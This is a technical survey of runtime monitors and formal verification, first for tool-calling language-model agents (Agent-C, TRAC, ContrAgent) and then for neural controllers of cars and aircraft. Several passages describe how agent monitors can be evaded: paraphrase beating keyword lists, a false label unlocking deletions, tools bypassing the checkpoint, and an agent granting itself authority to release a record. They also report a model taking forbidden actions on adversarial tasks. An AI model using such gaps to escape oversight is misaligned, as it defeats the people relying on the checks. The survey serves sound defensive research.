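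Another option is to treat runs as finite, which suits agents whose sessions end. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. In this setting every formula is monitorable. The response rule is currently violated while a request is open and currently satisfied once it is answered, and the end of the session makes the current verdict final. However, the final verdict may come too late to be useful. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which supervises agents and blocks an action only when a violation has become permanent. A missing response therefore blocks nothing during the session and counts as a failure at the end.

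Winkler and colleagues also compare automata with progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Under progression, (¬delete) U backup stays unchanged after a step with neither event, becomes "true" after a backup, and becomes "false" after a deletion. Progression avoids building a large automaton in advance. It handled 18% more of their benchmark problems than automata did, because the automata construction timed out on large formulas. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods worked, automata were about twice as fast.

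Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove that progression yields the correct three-valued verdicts if the software can recognise every leftover formula that is always true or always false. Every step of their proof is checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. After the legal hold, the leftover formula requires both "eventually delete" and "never delete". A program that checks only for the literal formula "false" would miss this contradiction, so Winkler and colleagues test at each step whether anything can still satisfy the leftover formula. They note that no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case once formulas can compare numbers from different steps.

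### Monitors for language-model agents

The three-state monitor is a flawed safeguard for an agent because, after one backup of any file, it permits the deletion of every file. People want a rule that applies to each file separately, but plain LTL has no variables for files.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a rule language with such variables. It works on tool calls, the structured requests by which a language model acts on databases, files and other software. Its main forms are Before, After, Seq (one call and then another must occur), Forall and Exists. The backup rule is

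Before(delete(file = f₁), True, backup(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂)

where "True" means that the requirement applies to every deletion. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic: for every time t at which the agent calls "delete", there is an earlier time t′ at which it called "backup" with the same file. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored facts, such as who owns an order, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply.

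When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of past calls and uses the automatic prover Z3 to check whether at least one complete run that begins this way satisfies the rules. If Z3 confirms that one does, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the model has to generate another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies before a call, it complies afterwards, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. Agent-C also refuses a call when Z3 runs out of time, which reduces completeness but doesn't affect soundness.

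Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a written policy for each domain. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
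|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

The theorem predicts perfect conformance, so observing it mainly confirms that the software works. It's weaker evidence that the rules capture the policy. The utility figures are more informative, because refusing calls could easily have made the agents less useful. But part of the gain in utility is built into the measure, since a completed task counts only if the agent complied.

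Two rival safeguards did worse than Agent-C on the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules when the agent is about to act, reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility. DynaGuard, a language model that judges compliance with a written policy, reached 77.1% and 9.6%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's utility was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's checking raised Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

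In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the written policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, conformance was 100% and utility was 42.1%, the same as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules included some unnecessary checks. The result is encouraging, but equal scores on one set of tasks don't prove that the two sets of rules are equivalent.

Many policies concern what an agent writes as well as which tools it calls. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must greet the customer warmly and state its identification number before any further conversation. In the paper's method, TRAC, a labelling function, which can be a language model, lists the propositions that are true at each step of the conversation. Progression then applies the temporal rule to these labels. TRAC works on live systems and old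 logs, and it reports the steps that led to each verdict.

TRAC was tested on logs of agents that planned deliveries, cooked in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. It was compared with language models that were given the whole log and asked to find the violations. With small models doing only the labelling, TRAC matched or beat the strongest of these. In controlled tests, the language models reasoned less accurately about time when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more rules. The reference verdicts came from the same progression method with perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower TRAC's score. The comparison therefore supports having the model identify events and the derived monitor check their order.

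### Checking monitors against each other

A correct method for constructing a monitor can still be implemented incorrectly. Running a second, independent monitor on the same record can reveal such faults. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* to check a monitor for a simulated agent that organises the evacuation of military casualties. They wrote their own monitor for the rules about order and timing, then gave the same rules to MonPoly, an established engine for temporal logic with variables and time windows. Over 18 traces with 32 time points in total, both monitors reported violations at the same six points and no others.

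Kekatos and colleagues repeated the exercise with a third engine, DejaVu, which found five of the six breaches. It missed the breach of the rule that a flight for an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report. The flight had all the required clearances but left too late. The standard version of DejaVu supports variables but not time windows, so they had to give it the rules without their deadlines, and its answer was correct for those rules. MonPoly's logic is limited in a different way. An open path from a casualty's record to a forbidden computer can have any length, so no single formula in that logic can forbid such paths in networks of every size.

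Agreement between two engines is evidence that they are correct, but both may share a mistake. In 2019, Schneider, Basin, Krstić and Traytel used Isabelle to prove a monitor for MonPoly's kind of logic correct, then extracted a working program from the formal development, which became known as VeriMon. When they compared its output with that of two unverified monitors, including MonPoly, they found inputs on which the answers differed. People who use a faster unverified monitor can therefore still use a verified one as an oracle for testing it.

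All these comparisons start from a record of events that every engine uses without checking. Kekatos and colleagues found that the code in their system that exported this record for the other engines had put some events at the wrong time points.

### What counts as a deletion

The theorems apply to a sequence of steps at which "delete" and "backup" are already true or false. The formula does not specify which real events make them so. An agent with command-line access can destroy a file by deleting it, overwriting it, or running a script that does either. A call to a backup tool may fail, or may copy the file onto the disk that the agent is about to erase.

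Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states that a record is good enough when histories that require different verdicts look different in it. If two such histories look the same, no monitor that uses only that record can be right about both. For example, if the log contains only the names of the tools an agent called, a command that lists files and a command that deletes them both appear as "run command", so even a perfectly derived monitor has to be wrong about one of them. Refusing both is safe but blocks harmless work.

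The record also determines what counts as a "step". If somebody filters out events that seem irrelevant, "within three steps" covers a longer stretch of the real run. The opposite mistake is to split one tool call into several steps because it made several facts true at once. Kekatos and colleagues point out that this distorts every time limit without causing any visible error.

One way to assign the symbols is by fixed tests. Xiao and colleagues test, for example, whether the agent called a given tool, or whether an argument or result matches a pattern. These tests always give the same answer for the same call, but "backup" then means only that the backup tool returned the word "success". For free text, Kekatos and colleagues used a fixed list of telltale words, which anyone can evade by paraphrasing.

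A language model handles paraphrase better but makes mistakes, and Alamdari and colleagues' soundness theorem holds only for a labelling function that makes none. Under the backup rule, a single false report of a backup makes the monitor's verdict permanently "true", and the agent may then delete anything. If the labeller has an independent 1% chance of making such a report at each step, the chance of at least one within 200 steps is about 87%. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that resets after a definite verdict, partly because labels are unreliable.

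The monitor may also rely on evidence that the agent itself supplies. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records it. The monitor can check that the agent called this tool first, but not that the customer agreed. In Kekatos and colleagues' system, the agent could grant itself the authority to release a record and then release it without violating the rule that required prior authority. They fixed this by recording who issued each authority and ignoring any issued by the agent.

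### From detecting to preventing

Monitors as Bauer and colleagues define them only detect violations. To prevent violations, a monitor must sit between the agent and its tools, where it can block a call. Ferrando proves that this works under four conditions: every effect passes through the monitor, each check uses the true history, the monitor rejects every unsafe call, and a rejection or monitor failure blocks the call. The first condition is easy to violate without noticing. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could put a record on a forbidden computer without passing the check.

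The three-state monitor also needs a change before it can serve as a checkpoint. On the second trace, its verdict becomes "false" when the agent tries to delete, and stays false even if the checkpoint stops the deletion. The agent could then never make its backup and delete the file properly. Ferrando solves this by judging each request against the effects that actually took place, and leaving the history of refused attempts to a separate monitor for auditors.

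Refusing tool calls is enough to enforce rules that an agent breaks by acting, but it can't enforce "answered within three steps", because refusing calls produces no answer. An enforcer has to step in while an answer is still possible, so it needs a model of the environment that covers how long the tools take and what other people and systems may do in the meantime. The formula doesn't contain that model. Alamdari and colleagues estimate the risk of a violation by having the agent's model generate several continuations, assuming that no new input arrives after the next step. If the risk is too high, their system asks for a different output, reminds the model of the rule, or switches to a safer model. This considerably reduced violations while largely preserving task performance.

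Kekatos and colleagues test each call on a copy of a simulated world and execute it only if the result is permitted. Over 400 simulated missions with a simple planner that didn't know the rules, violations fell from 77% to zero. Completed deliveries fell from 100% to 85%, and in all the abandoned missions the planner had no permitted destination within reach. The environment model was accurate by design because the experiments ran entirely in simulation. For a moving vehicle, the model has to describe physical motion, because a monitor that detects a collision is already too late.

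## Checks for neural controllers derived from a proof about the physics

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) discusses the rule that a car must stay at least one foot from other cars. To enforce it in time, a monitor has to check whether the car still has room to stop, which depends on its speed, its brakes, its reaction time and what the other car might do, none of which are in the rule. But if someone writes down the physics and proves that certain control decisions are safe, software can derive the check from that proof. The check also works for neural networks, and can sometimes establish before deployment that a network will control the machine safely for unlimited time.

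### Hybrid programs and control envelopes

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes such systems as hybrid programs, which are ordinary programs with differential equations added. Their main building blocks are:

- x := e gives x the value e, and x := * gives it an arbitrary value.
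- ?Q lets the run continue only if Q is true.
- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x change according to a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either of them, and α* repeats α any number of times.

The formula [α]P is true if P holds after every possible run of α. Since a run may stop at any moment, a proof of [α]P can show that P holds throughout a run as well as at its end.

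Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a car on a line. The specification is that its position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly, and it runs at least once every T seconds. The model has two parts:

- ctrl: v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)
- plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

"Plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system under control. The ctrl part is a control envelope, which permits a range of decisions and leaves the choice among them open. Here it permits every velocity that would keep the position positive for the next T seconds. One safety proof for the envelope therefore covers every controller that stays within it. The theorem is

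T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

The proof is by induction. Suppose p is positive when the controller chooses v. After t seconds the position is p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the position is still positive when the controller runs again, and the same argument applies to every later round. A condition that each round preserves is called an invariant. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such proofs by machine.

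### From the envelope to an arithmetic check

The theorem is about an abstract envelope, while the real controller is a piece of code or a neural network. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer had introduced earlier, connects the two by asking whether the envelope could have made the decision that the real controller made. Let p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ be the values after the decision. ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of ctrl leads from the old values to the new ones, and uses the proof rules of dL to remove the program from it. The step v := * becomes "there is a number v", the test becomes a condition on that number, and the equation v = v⁺ makes "there is" unnecessary. The result for the car is

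p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

So the controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that passes the test and reset the clock. Any program can evaluate this formula very quickly. Because every step of the rewriting is a proof step, the safety theorem applies to each decision that satisfies the formula.

Suppose p = 10 and T = 2. The check accepts v = −4, since 10 − 8 = 2 is positive. It rejects v = −6, since 10 − 12 = −2 is negative, even though the car would stay in the safe region for more than a second and a half. After two seconds at −4, the car is at position 2, and the check then accepts only velocities above −1.

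In this small example, ModelPlex returns the same test that a person wrote into the envelope, and the proof shows that the test is enough. Prebet and colleagues' model of highway driving is further from its specification, which requires only that two cars in one lane stay at least a car's length apart. To choose safely, the car behind must be able to stop short of where the car ahead would stop if that car braked as hard as it could.

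Suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², the reaction time is one second and the required distance is 5 metres. The car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and needs 90 metres to stop. The car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres. Braking at once avoids a collision if the gap is more than 55 metres. Keeping the same speed is safe only above 85 metres, because the car covers another 30 metres before it can react. Accelerating at 5 m/s² is safe only above 120 metres. None of these thresholds is in the specification. People worked out the general formula behind them, and KeYmaera X checked a proof that it holds for all braking rates, speeds and reaction times within stated limits.

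### A monitor, a shield and a query

Prebet and colleagues describe three uses of the derived formula. In one, a monitor checks each decision of the running controller against the formula and replaces a rejected decision with a fallback, such as braking. The VeriPhy tool chain generates such monitors as executable code, with proofs that also cover the machine's arithmetic.

A shield is less drastic. A neural network usually gives a probability for each action, so if the most probable action is unsafe, the next most probable may still be safe. Justified Speculative Control, the shielding method in the highway study, takes the most probable action that satisfies the formula. It can do this during reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, so the network can explore without trying actions that the proof excludes.

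The formula can also serve as a verification query, a question about all inputs of the network at once. For the car on a line, the query is whether

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

holds for every p, where v⁺ is now the network's output. Let T = 2. A network that computes v = −p/4 passes, because p − p/2 is positive whenever p is. A network that always answers −4 behaves well at p = 10 but fails for every p up to 8. A network that passes needs no monitor at all, which helps where no safe fallback exists.

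### VerSAILLE

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned the query into a general method, which they call VerSAILLE. Its input is a proved theorem of the form A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S, where A describes the starting conditions and S is the safety requirement. The proof supplies an invariant J, and ModelPlex supplies the monitor formula M. The soundness theorem is that if a sound verifier finds no state in J in which the network's output violates M, then

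A → [(network; plant)*] S

is true as well. The network has replaced the envelope, and the guarantee still has no time limit.

To state this theorem inside dL, Teuber and colleagues represent the network by a hybrid program, which they call its nondeterministic mirror, that computes the same function. If the network satisfies M everywhere in J, the envelope allows each of the network's decisions, so every run of the network's system is also a run of the system already proved safe. Runs that start in J never leave it, so the verifier can ignore all other states, such as p = −3 for the car on a line.

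This usefully divides the work between the dL proof, which deals with motion and time but doesn't cover the network's internals, and the verifier, which analyzes the network for only one decision. Other tools analyze the network and its surroundings together, step by step. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which aims to make such analysis scale better, defines safety over a fixed number of time steps. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip, and that approximation errors in step-by-step tools build up over time.

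A failed query is less conclusive than a passed one. The network may violate M only in states it never reaches, or the envelope may forbid decisions that are safe. People therefore have to examine the counterexamples, for instance by simulating them.

### How Mosaic splits the query

Most network verifiers can answer the query for the car on a line, because its conditions are linear. Realistic queries are harder. A stopping distance contains the square of the speed, and an envelope for aircraft combines many cases with "and" and "or". Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed layout, with one set of conditions on the inputs and a list of unsafe outputs. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which works in four steps:

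1. Enclose each curved condition between straight-line approximations.
2. Divide the inputs into pieces on which the same linear conditions hold, and collect all the unsafe outputs for a piece into one standard query.
3. Give each query to an ordinary verifier.
4. If the verifier reports a counterexample, find the surrounding region on which the network is a linear function. Then use an exact solver to decide whether the region contains a real violation or whether the approximation in step 1 produced a false one.

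The second step saves most of the computation. A naive method writes a separate query for every combination of conditions, so the verifier explores the same inputs repeatedly. In the aircraft study, naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000. The fourth step makes the method complete. Teuber and colleagues prove that, for networks made of linear pieces, Mosaic reports a violation exactly when there is one.

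People can also keep the curves out of the query by doing more of the mathematics beforehand. Sirman, Conway and colleagues did this in *Vancomycert* (2026) for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys in high concentrations. The specification is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit. They proved in the proof assistant Rocq that it is enough for the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose to stay within the limit. Calculating the peak involves exponentials, but for a given patient the peak is proportional to the dose. The condition on the network is therefore linear, and the existing verifier Marabou can check it.

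Their guarantee also covers any number of doses, but it depends on a model that treats the body as a single volume. It rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would pass, and the infection would go untreated.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE and Mosaic to neural networks for an airborne collision avoidance system. These networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, or not to. There is one network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 units. The specification is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues supplied the envelope and the invariant.

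The study covered every input within fixed ranges of height, vertical speed and time to the encounter, for cases where the other aircraft flies level. The table gives the results. A counterexample region is a set of inputs that contains at least one violation.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
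| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

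The checks on the unsafe networks took a long time because they listed every region. Finding the first counterexample took between about two minutes and an hour and a half. In one counterexample, the network's instruction to the pilot changes from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact step because the approximations alone gave false counterexamples.

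The two safe results don't cover cases where the other aircraft climbs or descends, and a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The study also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no manoeuvre is necessary. The proof therefore doesn't rule out collisions caused by the network wrongly giving this advisory.

These networks, with 270 units, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of units, but only for small changes around one chosen input, whereas a safety proof has to cover the whole invariant. In the worst case, Mosaic's running time grows exponentially with the number of units. The method can verify small control networks, but it is far from being able to verify a language model, which has millions of units.

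### Two highway networks that passed their tests

The highway study began as a challenge for a 2025 conference. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and networks trained to brake, idle or accelerate. Prebet and colleagues proved their two-car model safe and derived the query, then found that the query did not apply to the supplied networks. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. As the simulator was configured, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up.

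A correct proof about "brake" as written does not apply to a network whose "brake" can accelerate the car. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained a new network. The verifier took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. They simulated one input from each region, first in the simulator's default traffic and then with a car ahead that makes an emergency stop. The table shows how many of these simulations ended in a crash, for this network and for an improved one.

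| Network | Verification time | Crashes in default traffic | Crashes with a braking car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 hours | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 1.9 hours | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The first network could have avoided all its crashes by braking. It had not learned to do so because cars in the default traffic rarely brake hard. It also always trained with full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

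For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made emergency stops common during training and started most runs from states in which a crash was avoidable. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier. It then drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. By the calculation used for random testing, 1,000 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, if real driving resembles the tests. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions. The verifier's counts don't measure how often either network would crash on a road or show that the second is worse, because the verifier searches specifically for failures.

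The monitor and the shield worked much better than retraining. The first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead, all started from states in which a crash was avoidable. With either safeguard, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The shielded network idled in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored one never idled.

Some simulation results also contradicted the proof. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with a braking car ahead, the car driven by the second network would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as possible, which the theorem rules out. The simulator computes motion in short, discrete steps. With finer steps, the crashes under maximum braking disappeared, but in almost all of the cases the car still crashed under the network's control.

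Prebet and colleagues call such disagreements the model-to-simulation gap. They generally treated their model as right and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that this isn't always justified. They could have kept the simulator's odd "brake" and built a different model around it, but they didn't because the challenge had a written specification, which many projects lack.

The model covers a single lane, so it excludes cars cutting in. The networks also receive data on up to three further cars, and the query assumes that each is faster than the car behind it. On a road where these assumptions fail, the car may leave the invariant even if the network makes no mistake.

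### When the model of the world is wrong

ModelPlex can also derive a check on the physics. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) distinguishes controller monitors, which check decisions, from model monitors, which check whether the world has behaved as the equations predict. If the car on a line is at 10 with velocity −4, it should be at 6 one second later. If it is at 5 instead, perhaps because the road slopes, the equation p′ = v is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

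A model monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it has happened. A rejected decision, by contrast, has had no physical effect yet, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that replacing it with a safe one preserves the invariant. For a departure from the model, they prove only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had started when the departure began. The proof also assumes that the system's behavior matches the model again while the fallback operates. This assumption fails if, for example, a car is braking on ice and the model calculates its braking distance for dry asphalt.

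The monitor may also raise too many alarms to be useful. In the highway study, the simulator differed so much from the equations that a full model monitor would have switched off the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues instead checked only that the cars were still within the invariant, but still had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. Because the theorem's conditions did not fully hold, the shield's clean record is partly an experimental finding.

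Sensors add another difficulty, because the monitor receives only measurements, not true values. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by checking whether any true values within the sensor's margin of error could explain the readings. Suppose another aircraft flies at a constant speed that a sensor measures to within 0.1, and successive readings are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.75. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts all three. But the first reading implies a speed of at most 0.6, and the third implies a speed of at least 0.65. A monitor that tracks the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far detects this contradiction.

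Even this version assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit. It also requires the controller to be safe for every true value that fits the readings. The monitor still missed some violations in simulations of a water tank with inexact sensors, where about 6% of the steps it passed did not fit the model.

Fulton and Platzer's more ambitious reply is to start with several candidate models. The learning system takes only actions that are safe in all of them and discards a model when observations contradict it. Suppose the car may be on a flat road or on a slope that adds −1 to its velocity. At p = 10 with T = 2, the flat model permits velocities above −5 and the slope model only those above −4, so the car must choose a velocity above −4. If it then moves exactly as commanded, it can discard the slope model and use the wider range. One version of the algorithm gives priority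 to actions that help distinguish the models. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe in every remaining model.

Another approach is to include a tolerance in the model and measure how large it must be to cover the real software's behaviour. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for Autoware, an open-source driving system whose path-following controller is conventional code. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle reaches points on its planned path within a given tolerance, then checked recorded simulator runs against the conditions of that proof. The software met its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s. The check is a hand-made version of ModelPlex and covers only the recorded runs. The property also requires only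 that the car follow its planned path, so it can hold even if that path leads to a collision.

### Rounding errors

VerSAILLE's theorem treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round their results. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that this can invalidate an otherwise correct envelope. Its example is a robot that can only stop or move towards a wall. In exact arithmetic, the robot can safely stop right beside the wall, but with the slightest error in its velocity it will touch the wall. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still add up until the robot reaches the wall, so the designer has to let the robot reverse.

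For the car on a line, which can reverse, a stricter check is enough. If the actual velocity can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, the condition becomes p + T(v − δ) > 0. With p = 10, T = 2 and δ = 0.25, the car must choose a velocity above −4.75. At p = 0.3, it must choose one above 0.1, which moves it away from the boundary.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert express the requirement as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks the error. An envelope is robust if the controller can always win. The cruise-control envelope from the VerSAILLE study failed this test because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum force. They revised the envelope, proved it safe again and verified a network with 256 units. A tool then produced a version for simple hardware that stays within the permitted error. They did the same for the two safe aircraft networks. Allowing for errors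 raised verification time for "do not climb" from 19 to 27 minutes. The error bound can cover imprecise sensors and actuators as well as rounding, but someone must know how imprecise they are.

### Finding the envelope automatically

In all these cases, the hardest step is finding an envelope and proving it safe. *CESAR* (2023) automates part of this. The user leaves the control conditions in a model blank, and CESAR fills them in by treating the problem as a game between the controller and a hostile environment. The missing condition describes the situations in which the controller can win. For the car on a line, the user would leave the test in ctrl blank, and CESAR would derive p + Tv > 0 from the specification and the physics.

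Language models have extended this to much harder problems. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X tries it, and the model summarises what went wrong before it proposes another. With a limit of eight runs and 24 dollars of model use, the combination proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation could solve. One of them, about the coolant system of a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days. When the model saw its full list of failed attempts instead of the summaries, it proved two.

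Kabra and colleagues then removed some of the starting assumptions and asked the system for the envelopes themselves. It found verified envelopes for four of the five problems. In one problem, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but it can only add animals, and only at unpredictable intervals. The solution is to raise both populations to the levels where births and deaths balance, so they stay constant however long the next delivery takes.

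This is derivation by search, with KeYmaera X as the independent checker. The user still supplies the game, including its differential equations, and describes the kind of solution they want. KeYmaera X can confirm that the policy works for populations that follow those equations exactly, but ecologists would have to determine whether the animals in a particular forest do.

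## Vehicle: one specification compiled into a training loss and a verification query

The highway networks learned from a simulator's rewards, while the verifier checked them against a formula from a proof. Teams often write a property once for training and again for verification, and the two versions can differ. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports such discrepancies even for robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input not change the network's output much.

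*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of robustness for image classifiers. These classifiers score each possible label and choose the one with the highest score. One version of robustness requires the correct label to have the highest score, and the other requires the correct label's score to exceed a fixed threshold. A network can meet the threshold and still give the wrong answer. With a threshold of 4, for example, this happens if the correct label scores 5 and a wrong label scores 6.

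If the network is part of a larger program, a proof about that program also requires the property, in another format. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing the property once and a compiler that translates it for all three purposes.

### A car in a crosswind

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind of varying strength. At each step, a neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position relative to the centre line and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The specification for the whole system is that the car never leaves the road if the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

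Let s be the current reading, r the previous one and c the network's output. The network needs this property:

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − r| < 1.25

The car has just moved by about s − r, so without a correction it would next be at about 2s − r. The network's correction c moves it to about c + 2s − r. A change in the wind can shift the car from there by at most 1 metre, and sensor errors can shift it by at most 0.75 metres, because the error in s counts twice. The car therefore stays less than 3 metres from the centre, which also keeps the next reading within 3.25 metres. Daggitt and colleagues proved this by induction in the proof assistant Agda. As with a control envelope, one must still show that the network has the property.

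### The embedding gap

The program rescales readings from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, because networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale. So s becomes x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and r becomes x₁ = (r + 4)/8. A network verifier therefore works with x₀ and x₁, while people reason in metres. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two. Proof assistants can't handle large networks, and network verifiers can't analyse the surrounding program.

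It is easy to make mistakes when converting the property by hand. Suppose someone converts the limits on the readings but forgets to convert 2s − r, so the verifier checks that |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25. A network that ignores its inputs and always outputs −0.5 passes this check. Even without wind, a car steered by this network that starts at rest on the centre line would be 5 metres away from it by the fifth step.

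Vehicle's users write the property in metres and include the conversion in the specification. The compiler then translates the property into one about the network's raw inputs.

### Queries and a statement for Agda

A verification query asks for a counterexample. The network can violate the property by making c + 2s − r too low or too high, so Vehicle produces two queries. Both limit x₀ and x₁ to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which corresponds to readings from −3.25 to 3.25. They ask whether the network can produce an output c with

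- c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75, or
- c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25.

The property holds exactly if neither query has a solution. If the verifier finds one, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

The standard format for such queries, VNN-LIB, has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to eliminate s and r by solving equations, here s = 8x₀ − 4 and r = 8x₁ − 4. This is easy for two inputs, but a small image has 784, and the textbook method's running time can grow with the cube of the number of inputs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a method whose running time, on the paper's test specifications, grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. The method is sound if the algebra software that solves the equations is correct.

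Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal definition, could describe only one network at a time, and needed a couple of thousand lines for a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics. Version 2.0, which Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, has a formal grammar and allows several networks or several uses of one network. This makes it possible to check, for example, whether raising an input ever lowers the output.

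Vehicle also writes an Agda file that states the property in metres. The file declares the network as a postulate, a function without a definition. When Agda checks the file, it calls Vehicle to check whether the verifier has proved the property. Vehicle stores the result with a fingerprint of the network file, so the check fails if someone retrains the network. Agda doesn't check how the verifier reached its result, so both Vehicle and the verifier remain in the trusted base.

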